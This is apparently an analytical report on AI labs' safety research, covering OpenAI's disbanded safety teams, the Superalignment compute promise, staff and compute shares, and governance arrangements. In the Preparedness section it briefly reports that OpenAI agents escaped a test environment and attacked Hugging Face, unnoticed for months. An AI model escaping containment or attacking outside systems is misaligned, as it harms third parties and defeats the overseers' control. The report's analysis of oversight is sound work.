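The companies concentrated on alignment (getting models to behave as people intend) and on testing, most of which takes place before release. Only 4% of their papers, compared with 6% of the universities' papers, dealt with a category of high-risk uses and problems that included medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Six company papers covered persuasion, flattery and similar influences on users. No company or university paper covered addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them.

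Companies seem to study the faults their customers notice, though the numbers of papers on individual problems are small. Overall, the universities published a little over twice as many papers as the companies. On accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors, the universities published 28 papers and the companies 24. On misinformation, the universities published 53 and the companies only eight. A programmer soon notices faulty code and may switch to another model, but the people harmed by misinformation may not be using the model at all.

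This explanation fits medicine less well. Hospitals are potential customers, yet the companies published only nine papers mentioning hospitals or related terms, while universities published 53. Strauss and colleagues found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for a short list of words, so they probably missed some. University researchers may also have better access to doctors and patients.

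Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives for much of the gap, since a company that publishes evidence of harm from its own product could lose customers or help people sue it. They also blame a belief among some researchers that the greatest danger will come from future AI systems acting on their own. That belief leads researchers to study the model itself rather than how people use it, and it could shape a lab's research even if the lab had no rivals.

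A lack of data is another likely cause. Strauss and colleagues estimated that only 15–35% of the papers on testing dealt substantially with AI systems in use, and the proportion was similar at companies and universities. University researchers have no commercial reason to withhold findings about chatbots, but they can't see the records of how millions of people use them. Companies have those records but are less inclined to publish what they find. The race may make them more reluctant, because a lab may already be selling its next model by the time it has studied how the previous one affected users.

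Strauss and colleagues also found that the total number of papers on generative AI, not just safety papers, fell between 2023 and 2024, especially steeply at Google DeepMind. DeepMind's growing secrecy and its shift towards building Gemini could explain its decline, but not the declines at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. University preprints on AI more than tripled between 2021 and 2025, so gaps in the database may account for some of the fall.

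In the years the study covered, the companies published more on alignment and testing, and little on the safety of AI agents. There seems to be no later public count of the labs' own safety papers by topic, so it is unclear whether research on agent safety caught up once the labs began to depend on selling agents.

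## What happened to the labs' safety teams

Between May 2024 and August 2026, OpenAI closed or reorganized five safety groups. The groups did very different jobs, and only Superalignment worked mainly on long-horizon research, though critics often describe the changes as a continuous retreat from safety.

| Group | Task | Known size | Change | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Learning to control AI more intelligent than people | About 25 at the end | Closed, May 2024 | Other research teams |
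| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for much more capable AI | – | Closed, October 2024 | Several teams, including Mission Alignment |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission that such AI should benefit everyone | 7 | Closed, early 2026 | Other teams |
| Safety organisation | Making current models behave well and testing them | – | Put under a research executive, July 2026 | Same teams, new boss |
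| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from new models | – | Split up, July 2026 (OpenAI denies disbanding it) | Senior staff in existing teams |

### Superalignment and the promised compute

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and put Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike in charge. They had four years to work out how people could control an AI system more intelligent than all people combined. No such system existed, so customers had no immediate use for the answer. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

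For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) interviewed six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, and all of them said the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. Its much smaller allocation was part of the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews, but executives routinely turned the team down. According to a New Yorker report cited by Tech Brew, Superalignment got only about 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware.

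It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the wording was vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Under the last schedule, the New Yorker's figure would have been on track, and OpenAI would still have until July 2027 to deliver.

Senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it would honour the commitment (US Senate, 2024). Sam Altman replied publicly that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company" (NDTV). The original announcement partly supports him, since it expected many teams to contribute, although it called Superalignment the company's main research bet. However, it reserved the compute for the problem of controlling superintelligence. Safety work across the company also includes stopping today's chatbot from giving dangerous advice,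 which OpenAI would have had to pay for anyway.

The promise also became easier to keep as OpenAI grew. Measured by power use, a fifth of its fleet at the end of 2023 equaled about 2% of its fleet two years later. The real figure could be higher, because the compute OpenAI had "secured" may have included chips on order. Still, keeping the promise would have taken a large share of OpenAI's compute in the first year and a fairly small share by the third, when the company no longer had a Superalignment team to use it.

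The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that a lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Kahn does not say which projects received the chips instead, so it is plausible but unproven that they went directly to ChatGPT.

A personal conflict probably made the shortage worse. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Altman. Sutskever later testified that he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the directors of what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying", according to RTÉ. Altman was back within days, but Sutskever never returned to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team then had more trouble getting compute, because nobody left on it had enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the compute problems had existed from the beginning.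 If so, the failed firing cannot fully explain them, and competition for scarce chips becomes a more convincing explanation.

Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left, and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then reassigned the rest of the team. It said it was redistributing the work across the company, and Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that delaying a release for safety would be acceptable, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

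Altman and Brockman's plan for future safety work is more revealing than the reorganisation. By Kahn's account, they wanted much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about how to make later, more powerful ones safe. They had a scientific reason, since researchers may learn more from experiments on real models than from theory, but the plan was still a deliberate move away from long-term safety research. That is what one would expect from a lab under race pressure.

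Less than ten days after closing the team, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee that would spend 90 days reviewing its safeguards, Fortune (2024) reported. Such a committee can improve a lab's precautions, but it does not replace researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April, told Fortune (2024) in August that the company had gone from about 30 people working on the safety of very capable AI to about 16.

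### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team when its senior adviser, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024. The team's economists moved under OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and the other members joined several teams. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He complained that companies do not necessarily give safety "the attention it deserves by default". But he did not openly attack OpenAI, and he listed Altman among the people who had commented on a draft, according to Fortune.

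Some of the projects went to Mission Alignment, a team that Altman had announced in September 2024 with Joshua Achiam in charge. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI later moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist". He had left by August 2026.

Neither closure looks much like crowding out, since advising executives and promoting a mission require few chips, and seven people could hardly have made a difference to a race that involves thousands. The closures may have mattered more because they removed people whose job was to ask whether the company should change course, a loss that would not show up in a research budget.

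### Safety under a research executive

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Stan (2026) relays this news from Wired in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain temporarily took over his job. Stan notes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader.

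The change will not necessarily reduce safety research. An executive in charge of both subjects can move staff and chips in either direction, and she may understand safety researchers' requests better than someone who manages only products. But she can also move resources away from safety without persuading another executive. If her superiors judge her mainly by the next model's quality and timing, Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument suggests that safety work with no early results will suffer, even if she values it.

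OpenAI's Preparedness team, founded in 2023, studied whether new models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons. It also studied models that might manipulate people, improve themselves or escape human control, according to PCWPlus' *Állítólag újabb biztonsági csapatot oszlatott fel az OpenAI*, a Hungarian summary of a Financial Times report. The Financial Times said OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this in a statement to TNW (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026), saying that the research leaders for each kind of risk all reported to Jain.

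Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, but they disagree about whether this amounts to disbanding a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic in February to lead Preparedness, stayed to work on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. To tell whether there is less of this research, outsiders would need to know how many people still assess each risk and how much compute they have.

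The change looked bad because OpenAI had recently disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Then, in early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks had reached a threshold the company called critical. So some part of its safety process still worked after the split, although OpenAI has not said who decided to slow the work.

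According to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, Brockman said that more capable models needed stronger safeguards and that the new arrangement would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". OpenAI also described the change as streamlining before its planned share sale. The two reasons are compatible, but integration should leave at least as many people doing safety work, while streamlining could leave fewer.

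### Three dismissals and a resignation

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. OpenAI said all three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

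The three gave different accounts of why they were fired. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had asked to investigate the attack. He had been METR's technical contact and said talking to it was his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

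In a joint letter, the dismissed employees also denied leaking concerns to the news site The Information about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They feared that the company would use their dismissal to limit METR's access, and said current employees were afraid to speak up. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR.

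No one can check either account without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. Wang's explanation confirms a dispute about access to information, but not that she did anything wrong. A company may have good reason to fire someone and still frighten her colleagues, especially if it won't explain the decision. METR's future access will be a better test of the researchers' main fear than either side's statements.

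David Robinson's resignation is better evidence about race pressure. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, and he argued in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October that the company's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He blamed its culture rather than a missing rule, and wanted OpenAI to work with the rigour of a nuclear power plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that OpenAI's method of releasing models and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures".

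OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson saw many launches from the inside, so he was well placed to judge how rushed they were. But his complaint was mostly about precautions, and a lab that rushes its launches may still be increasing its spending on safety research.

### Separate and embedded teams

A separate safety team can choose questions that no product team needs answered. If it has its own budget, outsiders can compare what it receives with what the company promised. Its leader can openly disagree with the people who want to release a model. Closing the team also attracts attention, as it did at OpenAI.

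An embedded team works alongside the people who build the model, so it can see problems early, when they are still easy to fix. It may also be able to use experiments the developers already planned to run. TNW points out that a central risk team's warnings can end up being recorded and then ignored. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, discussed the possible benefits of embedding the Superalignment researchers in 2024, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

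Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes how idealistic teams inside companies tend to fail. After a company creates the team, executives lose interest and it gradually loses its funding. Some members complain publicly. The company then breaks up the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Platformer's earlier examples are Frances Haugen, who became a whistleblower at Meta, and Google's AI ethics team, which fell apart after the company's dispute with the researcher Timnit Gebru. Both cases predate ChatGPT, so ordinary commercial pressure can produce this pattern without a race between frontier labs.

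Superalignment's history shows that a name, a famous leader and a public promise do not protect a separate team if other executives control its chips. The team might have done better with less independence and a stronger advocate, as IBM's researchers did under James McGroddy. Embedding safety researchers in product teams suits those who improve human feedback or test a new model, because they need constant access to the model. Researchers with theories about systems that do not exist yet gain little from this arrangement, and their managers will be tempted to give them more urgent work.

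If the same people kept publishing with comparable compute, that would show only that their research had continued after the merger. If embedding works better, those researchers should also persuade developers to change a model more often than before. A lab could record how many serious warnings its safety staff raised, how quickly managers responded and how many releases changed as a result. Better still, it could embed some groups, keep others of similar size separate for a year, and compare them.

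The evidence from OpenAI weakly favours embedding. According to TNW, the agents' breakout went unnoticed for months, while Preparedness was still a single team. The company slowed its next model only after the team was split. But the old team may have lacked access to the agents' records, and the threshold that led to the slowdown came from the kind of framework that team had been set up to apply.

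### Safety teams at other labs

Anthropic gained some of the people OpenAI lost. Leike joined in May 2024 to lead research on problems similar to those he had been studying, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed that August. Some of Superalignment's research therefore moved to a competitor. Anthropic has lost people too, including Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research. He resigned in February 2026, writing that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions.

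Google DeepMind's safety team grew while OpenAI's was shrinking. Rohin Shah and two colleagues wrote in August 2024 that their AGI safety and alignment team had grown by 39% the previous year and by another 37% so far that year. The team nearly doubled in less than two years, while Google was trying to catch up with ChatGPT. This shows that a lab can expand safety research while it is behind, though growth in 2024 is weak evidence of what happened after Google's reorganisation in August 2026.

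Meta had adopted something like Brockman's arrangement earlier, in November 2023, when it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to its generative AI products group. Meta later described safety work as "integrated into" capabilities research, which is consistent with that decision. In January 2026 CNN reported that three members of xAI's already small safety team had left, while the company was facing an outcry over sexualised images made with its chatbot, Grok.

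These differences make it unlikely that race pressure alone determines what happens to a safety team. Anthropic and DeepMind faced the same competitors as OpenAI in 2024, yet they were hiring safety researchers. OpenAI had just been through a leadership fight in which the co-leader of its Superalignment team was on the losing side. However, OpenAI's failures were also unusually easy to see, because it had made a measurable promise and had named, separate safety teams whose closure made headlines.

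### How much the race explains

Race pressure probably contributed to three of OpenAI's five changes, but it does not fully explain any of them. The case is strongest for the Superalignment team, because executives repeatedly refused it a scarce resource that people on more urgent projects also wanted. But the team itself ended because both of its leaders had left.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team also closed when its leader left, and no particular move by a rival seems to have prompted the closure. The Mission Alignment team closed within a few months of OpenAI's code red over Gemini 3, but it had only seven employees, so closing it could have freed almost no compute. The timing is therefore weak evidence that race pressure led to the closure.

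The two changes in July 2026 are harder to classify. They came four months after Fidji Simo called Anthropic's progress a wake-up call. Calcalist puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $47 billion that August, compared with OpenAI's $40 billion. OpenAI was also preparing for a share sale that could value it at around $1 trillion, and any company in that position might simplify its organisation to please investors. But OpenAI needs investors' money partly to buy chips for the race, so this explanation is not completely separate from race pressure. Heidecke's departure could also have prompted a reorganisation on its own.

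The dismissals resulted most directly from a dispute over confidential information. A race makes a leak more damaging, but companies without close rivals also fire people who break confidentiality rules. If OpenAI lets METR continue its work and gives Balesni's research on monitoring to someone else with the same compute, it will have lost three people without reducing the research. If it does neither, the three researchers' explanation will become much more plausible.

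## How much staff, compute and money go to safety

Public estimates put safety teams at under 5% of staff at every frontier lab. OpenAI's reorganisations show where particular safety researchers went, but not how many people the company employs on safety or how much compute they have. Figures for compute and money are more detailed, especially for Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares, but they cover research as a whole, not safety research alone.

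### Figures for each lab

Arb Research estimated what share of each lab's staff was on its safety team in 2025. It used only public information and spent about two hours on each entry in its review. Its figures are upper limits, so they do not reliably rank the labs. Anthropic's limit is 5% and OpenAI's is 3%, but the true shares could be, for example, 2.5% at Anthropic and 2.9% at OpenAI.

OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The figures come from audited accounts that the writer Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier, but those payments do not show whether OpenAI used the compute to run experiments or to answer customers' questions. The trade publication R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development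 (R&D) spending at $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026.

Dashes in the table mark gaps.

| Lab | Measure | Figure | Date | What was counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Total staff | 5,300 | September 2026 | All employees | Nolan |
| Anthropic | Safety staff | Under 5% of staff | 2025 | Safety teams, people only | Arb Research |
| Anthropic | Research compute | $4.1 billion | 2025 | Reported cost of training models | Epoch AI |
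| Anthropic | Research spending | $9.74 billion | First half of 2026 | R&D, including costs other than compute | R&D World |
| Google DeepMind | Safety staff | Under 3% of staff | 2025 | Safety teams, people only | Arb Research |
| Google DeepMind | Total spending | £1.3 billion | 2024 | Leaves out most costs, such as compute for Gemini | Arb Research |
| Google DeepMind | Total staff, research compute | – | – | – | – |
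| OpenAI | Safety staff | Under 3% of staff | 2025 | Safety teams, people only | Arb Research |
| OpenAI | Research compute | About half of its compute | 2025 | All R&D | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI | Total spending | $34 billion | 2025 | All operating costs | Cape Fear Advisors |
| OpenAI | Total staff | – | – | – | – |
| Meta | Total staff | Just under 3,000 | October 2025 | AI organisation after the job cuts | Press reports |
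| Meta | Safety staff | Under 2% of staff | 2025 | Safety teams, people only | Arb Research |
| Meta | Research compute | – | – | – | – |
| SpaceXAI | Safety staff | Under 1% of staff | 2025 | Safety teams at xAI, people only | Arb Research |
| SpaceXAI | Total staff, research compute | – | – | – | – |
| All five | Research staff, safety budget | – | – | – | – |

Multiplying Anthropic's 5% by its 5,300 employees would give a limit of 265 safety staff, but the two figures come from different years. If Anthropic mostly hired salespeople between those years, the share will have fallen. The limits for Google DeepMind and Meta also depend on whether "all staff" means the lab or its far larger parent company.

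Arb Research also averaged three outside ratings of the labs' safety. Anthropic scored 51%, OpenAI 33%, Google DeepMind 27%, and Meta and xAI 17% each. Anthropic has both the highest score and the highest upper limit on safety staff. The ratings are weak evidence about research, because a lab might improve its score by publishing a better policy without hiring any researchers.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

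Anthropic's operating expenses in the first half of 2026 were about $17 billion. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) lists $8.95 billion for compute and infrastructure, $3.15 billion for staff, and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships, which leaves about $1.7 billion for everything else.

These accounts allow one comparison over time that uses the same definition. Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Adding that period's operating loss to its revenue gives total operating expenses of about $3.3 billion. Compute spending nearly quadrupled in a year, while its share of expenses fell from 71% to 53%. The smaller share does not necessarily mean that research lost funding, because the costs that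 grew faster than compute include researchers' pay.

The R&D figure of $9.74 billion is larger than Anthropic's whole compute bill, so at least $0.8 billion of it must have gone to something else, presumably mostly salaries. The figure also gives a rough minimum for research compute. Suppose R&D World used the same accounts, and R&D included all of Anthropic's non-compute costs except sales. Those costs come to about $4.9 billion, so the remaining $4.9 billion of R&D must have been compute. That is about 55% of Anthropic's compute spending, and the true share would be higher if some of the salaries went to people outside research.

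Epoch AI's figures for 2025 imply a similar share, about 60%, although it calls them somewhat speculative because they come from press reports of Anthropic's finances. The two figures are too rough to show a trend, but they suggest that Anthropic spent at least as much on compute for research as for customers, even while its sales grew more than tenfold in a year. If safety researchers there are short of chips, the chips they lack are probably going more to other researchers than to customers.

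Serving customers also became much cheaper relative to sales. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. The 48 cents covered both research and serving customers, but it was less than the 60 cents per dollar of revenue that Epoch AI estimates serving customers alone cost in 2025.

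The ratio rose again in the third quarter, to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese news brief, reports that $5 billion of the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in those three months was for short-term contracts. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. Anthropic's compute therefore grew less than its spending on it. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so the high price also suggests that it was short of chips rather than money. Lending chips to a safety team is unusually expensive at such a time.

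Accounting can also change an activity's share of expenses even when the research hasn't changed. Anthropic's third-quarter expenses of $17.5 billion included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Compute was 57% of expenses with those charges and 64% without them. The charges would also have made a safety budget look smaller as a share of expenses.

Staff costs were less than a fifth of Anthropic's expenses in the first half of 2026. The salaries of a safety team with 5% of the staff, on average pay, would therefore have been about 0.9% of expenses. Whether safety receives 1% of Anthropic's money or 5% depends mainly on how much compute the safety teams use, which is missing from the table.

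Even a small share of Anthropic's compute budget is now a lot of money. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) estimates that the company spends close to $40 billion a year on compute, compared with $433 million in 2023. A safety team with 1% of the current budget would have about $400 million a year, almost as much as the whole company spent in 2023. But if total compute spending grows fourfold a year, a team whose compute budget doubled every year would still see its share halve every year. At OpenAI, where compute spending grows threefold a year, the same team's share would fall by a third every year.

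### How the share depends on what counts as safety

A lab's safety staff may include people who study how to align future models, people who test a model before release, and people who stop customers from misusing it. The number of safety staff depends heavily on which of these groups the definition includes.

| What counts as safety | People | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research alone | 15 | 1.5% |
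| Alignment research and evaluations for release | 25 | 2.5% |
| Both of these, plus misuse filters and account bans | 50 | 5% |
| All of these, plus training on human feedback | 110 | 11% |

A broad total can hide one kind of safety work crowding out another. If the lab moved ten of its 15 alignment researchers to misuse filters, the 5% figure would stay the same.

The real labs' teams differ in the same way. According to Arb Research, xAI had two safety teams in 2025, Applied Safety and Model Evaluation, and both nominally focused on misuse. Counting only alignment research might therefore reduce xAI's share from under 1% to almost nothing. Anthropic had 13 safety teams. Several studied alignment, but the list also includes Trust and Safety, Societal Impacts and a team that studies the welfare of AI models, which many definitions of safety research would leave out. OpenAI's list includes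 two committees.

Misuse filters are particularly likely to distort figures for safety compute. A filter that checks every conversation needs more chips as the number of customers grows, so a lab that counted those chips as safety compute could report a large increase every year without starting a new research project.

Preventing misuse can also protect a lab's business. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that customers who broke Anthropic's rules accounted for 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Some outside experts think that much of this was distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Closing such accounts reduces revenue now but makes the model harder to copy. Race pressure would encourage a lab to hire more staff for this work, and the lab might well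 count them in its safety headcount.

Evaluations for release are harder to classify. OpenAI publishes a report called a system card with each major model, and Arb Research found that these 60-page documents now contain much of the company's public safety work. A count of safety work that excluded evaluations would therefore miss a large part of what OpenAI does. But a lab that releases twice as many models needs about twice as many evaluations, so evaluation work can grow quickly without any progress on how to control more capable systems.

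The count of safety staff depends most on whether it includes people who train models on human feedback. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff across the industry are, "in some sense", trying to align models by adjusting their outputs. Many of them would have jobs even if nobody at their companies cared about safety. Arb estimates that the equivalent of only 10 to 50 full-time staff, including people outside the labs, research how to remove dangerous knowledge from models.

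One way to account for mixed work is to count only the extra cost of safety. Suppose a lab spends $100 million on a training run that makes a model both more useful and safer, and would have spent $90 million if it had cared only about usefulness. The safety cost is then $10 million. Like the question of crowding out, this method compares what the lab did with what it would otherwise have done. However, the lab's managers would have to guess the $90 million figure, because that training run never happened.

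### Why headcount is becoming a weaker measure

Arb Research notes that its staff shares do not count "the AIs", an omission that matters more each year. OpenAI's own figure is 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, which would give an organisation of 100 researchers the equivalent of 570 agents working beside them. The amount of work a team can do depends heavily on how many of those agents it gets.

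Suppose ten of the 100 researchers, or 10% of the staff, work on safety. If each of them uses two agents, the safety team provides 30 of the organisation's 670 daily workdays, or 4.5%. If each uses 12, the team provides 130, or 19%.

AI agents run on chips, so managers who allocate compute now allocate research labour too. A lab could keep every member of a safety team, assign most of the agents to work on the main model, and report a stable headcount. It could also double the safety team's output without hiring anyone, by giving it more agents. Headcount was a better measure of safety effort when researchers did most of their own programming, because a lab usually had to reassign people to shift work to another subject.

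Workdays are also a poor substitute for headcount, because an agent's workday may be worth more or less than a person's, depending on the task, and some agents will spend theirs on experiments that lead nowhere. Agents may also do better work in some subjects than in others, so safety and capabilities teams with equal numbers of agents might not get equal amounts of useful work.

People still matter for choosing research questions and deciding whether to trust the results. According to Franzen, Anthropic's prospectus warns that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with autonomous systems. If a lab employs 20% more reviewers while its agents produce three times as much code, each reviewer has two and a half times as much to check. For this kind of safety work, the ratio of reviewers to agent output is more informative than the reviewers' share of the staff.

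Headcount also treats a leader with enough influence to get chips for a safety team as just one employee among thousands.

### Disclosures that would settle the shares

The most useful disclosure would be a breakdown of each lab's compute by purpose, covering at least two years and using the same definitions throughout. It would separate alignment research, evaluations for release, misuse filters, other research, final training runs and serving customers. Compute used by agents would be counted under the project they were working on. The labs would need to report chip-hours, adjusted for how powerful the chips are, rather than spending, because the price of compute can change sharply from one quarter to the next, as it did for Anthropic.

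Readers would also need the total for research, not just for the whole company. If safety research used 2% of a lab's compute and all research used 50%, safety would have 4% of research compute. If the lab then doubled its compute and used all the new chips to serve customers, safety's share of total compute would fall to 1%, but its share of research compute would still be 4%. The share of research compute shows more directly whether other research is displacing safety research.

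Staff figures would use the same categories and count full-time equivalents, so someone who spent one day a week on safety would count as a fifth of a person. They would also separate researchers from other staff, so hiring salespeople would not look like a cut to safety.

Labs reorganise often, so they would need to recalculate earlier years' figures whenever their definitions of safety work changed. When OpenAI moved the members of its Preparedness team into other groups, a count of safety teams could have fallen even if everyone had continued the same work. Clear definitions would also have made OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute for safety much easier to check.

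An outside auditor would have to check the classification, because a lab can have reasons to overstate or understate how much it devotes to safety. It may want to look generous when it recruits safety researchers or talks to regulators, and frugal when it talks to investors. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

Some companies already publish a partial breakdown of their spending. Minimax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI developers, went public in January 2026, and Epoch AI used their financial documents to separate R&D compute from staff costs and the compute that served customers. R&D compute was about 45% of Minimax's expenses in the first three quarters of 2025 and 59% of Z.ai's in the first half. Neither breakdown has a category for safety, but a company that can separate out its R&D compute could probably also divide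 its research by project.

Labs could object that publishing how they divide their compute would show rivals how much they were using for the next model. Percentages would reveal less than chip-hours, and a six-month delay would make them less useful to a competitor. Labs would also have to report the percentages for each quarter, because a lab that took chips from safety researchers for three months before a launch and returned them afterwards could otherwise report a steady annual share.

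## Arrangements meant to protect research from the race

### Ring-fenced compute

Ring-fencing means that a lab sets aside staff, compute or money that managers may not move to other work. It protects slow projects from losing chips just before a release, when managers in a race are most tempted to take them. Xerox did something similar when it kept about a quarter of its research and development money in a central group. The best-known attempt among frontier labs was OpenAI's 20% compute promise to its Superalignment team, which left executives free to review the team's compute every quarter.

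A binding promise has to state how much compute the researchers get, how often, and on which chips. Suppose a lab with a million chips reserves 50,000 of them, or 5%, for long-horizon research. If it promised a fixed 50,000 chips and its fleet quadruples, the researchers' share falls to 1.25%. If it promised 5% and loses half its chips, they get only 25,000. The lab could instead promise 5% or the number of chips it reserved last year, whichever is larger. It would also have to deliver the chips every month, because if it promised only a total over four years, executives could postpone most of it until the fourth.

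Even when a lab reserves chips for a research team, managers can divert the team by giving it more urgent work. Someone who is not responsible for the next release therefore has to decide which projects can use the reserved chips.

Strict ring-fencing also wastes chips, because experiments come in bursts. If the team has 50,000 chips and uses 30,000 in a typical month, the other 20,000 sit idle while other researchers wait for chips. Lending out the idle chips makes sense, but borrowers will want to keep them when a launch is close. A lab could make borrowers return 120 chip-hours for every 100 they take, so that they borrow only when they need to.

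Someone has to check that a research team gets the compute it was promised. The researchers know what they receive, but they could lose their jobs for complaining in public. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have "employee-like access" to the company. These evaluators could compare the compute a team was promised with what it got, provided the lab let them see budgets and publish their findings.

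Recruitment gives labs another reason to keep such promises. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He gives no figures and has an obvious interest in making this claim. But OpenAI lost Jan Leike to Anthropic after the dispute over compute and still moved away from long-term safety research.

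### What OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust can decide

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still has formal control of it. In the restructuring of October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation received about a quarter of the company's shares and the right to appoint its directors. The foundation's safety and security committee can stop the release of a model, but that power does not extend to how many chips a research team gets. Directors could still insist on a protected research budget and replace a chief executive who ignored it.

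OpenAI's earlier nonprofit board had to reverse its firing of Sam Altman after most of the staff threatened to leave. A board will find it hard to protect research if the company's executives and researchers can all leave together.

The foundation can also pay for research outside the company. It has pledged $25 billion for health research and "AI resilience", which includes protection against the risks of AI. But its wealth is mostly OpenAI shares. Its quarter of the company is worth $125 billion if OpenAI is valued at $500 billion, and $250 billion if it is valued at $1 trillion. The foundation can therefore afford more slow research if OpenAI does well in the race, which gives it a reason not to hold the company back.

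According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust are financially disinterested, and the trust's shares pay it nothing. The trust generally elects and can remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, but it has no vote on other shareholder matters. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on those matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

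The trust can therefore influence research budgets only through the directors it chooses. Boards usually approve a company's overall spending and let managers divide chips among teams from week to week. If managers starved a project, the trustees would have to find out, replace directors and wait for the new board to act, and several new models might come out in the meantime. Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

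For now, slow research at Anthropic depends mainly on what its founders want. Under the company's structure, outside shareholders will not have enough votes to force cuts, a protection that DuPont's managers lacked.

### Separate companies for slower research

Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that commercial deadlines would not distract it. It still had no product in July 2026, when Nvidia took a substantial stake. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expected the money to increase its compute tenfold within 12 months.

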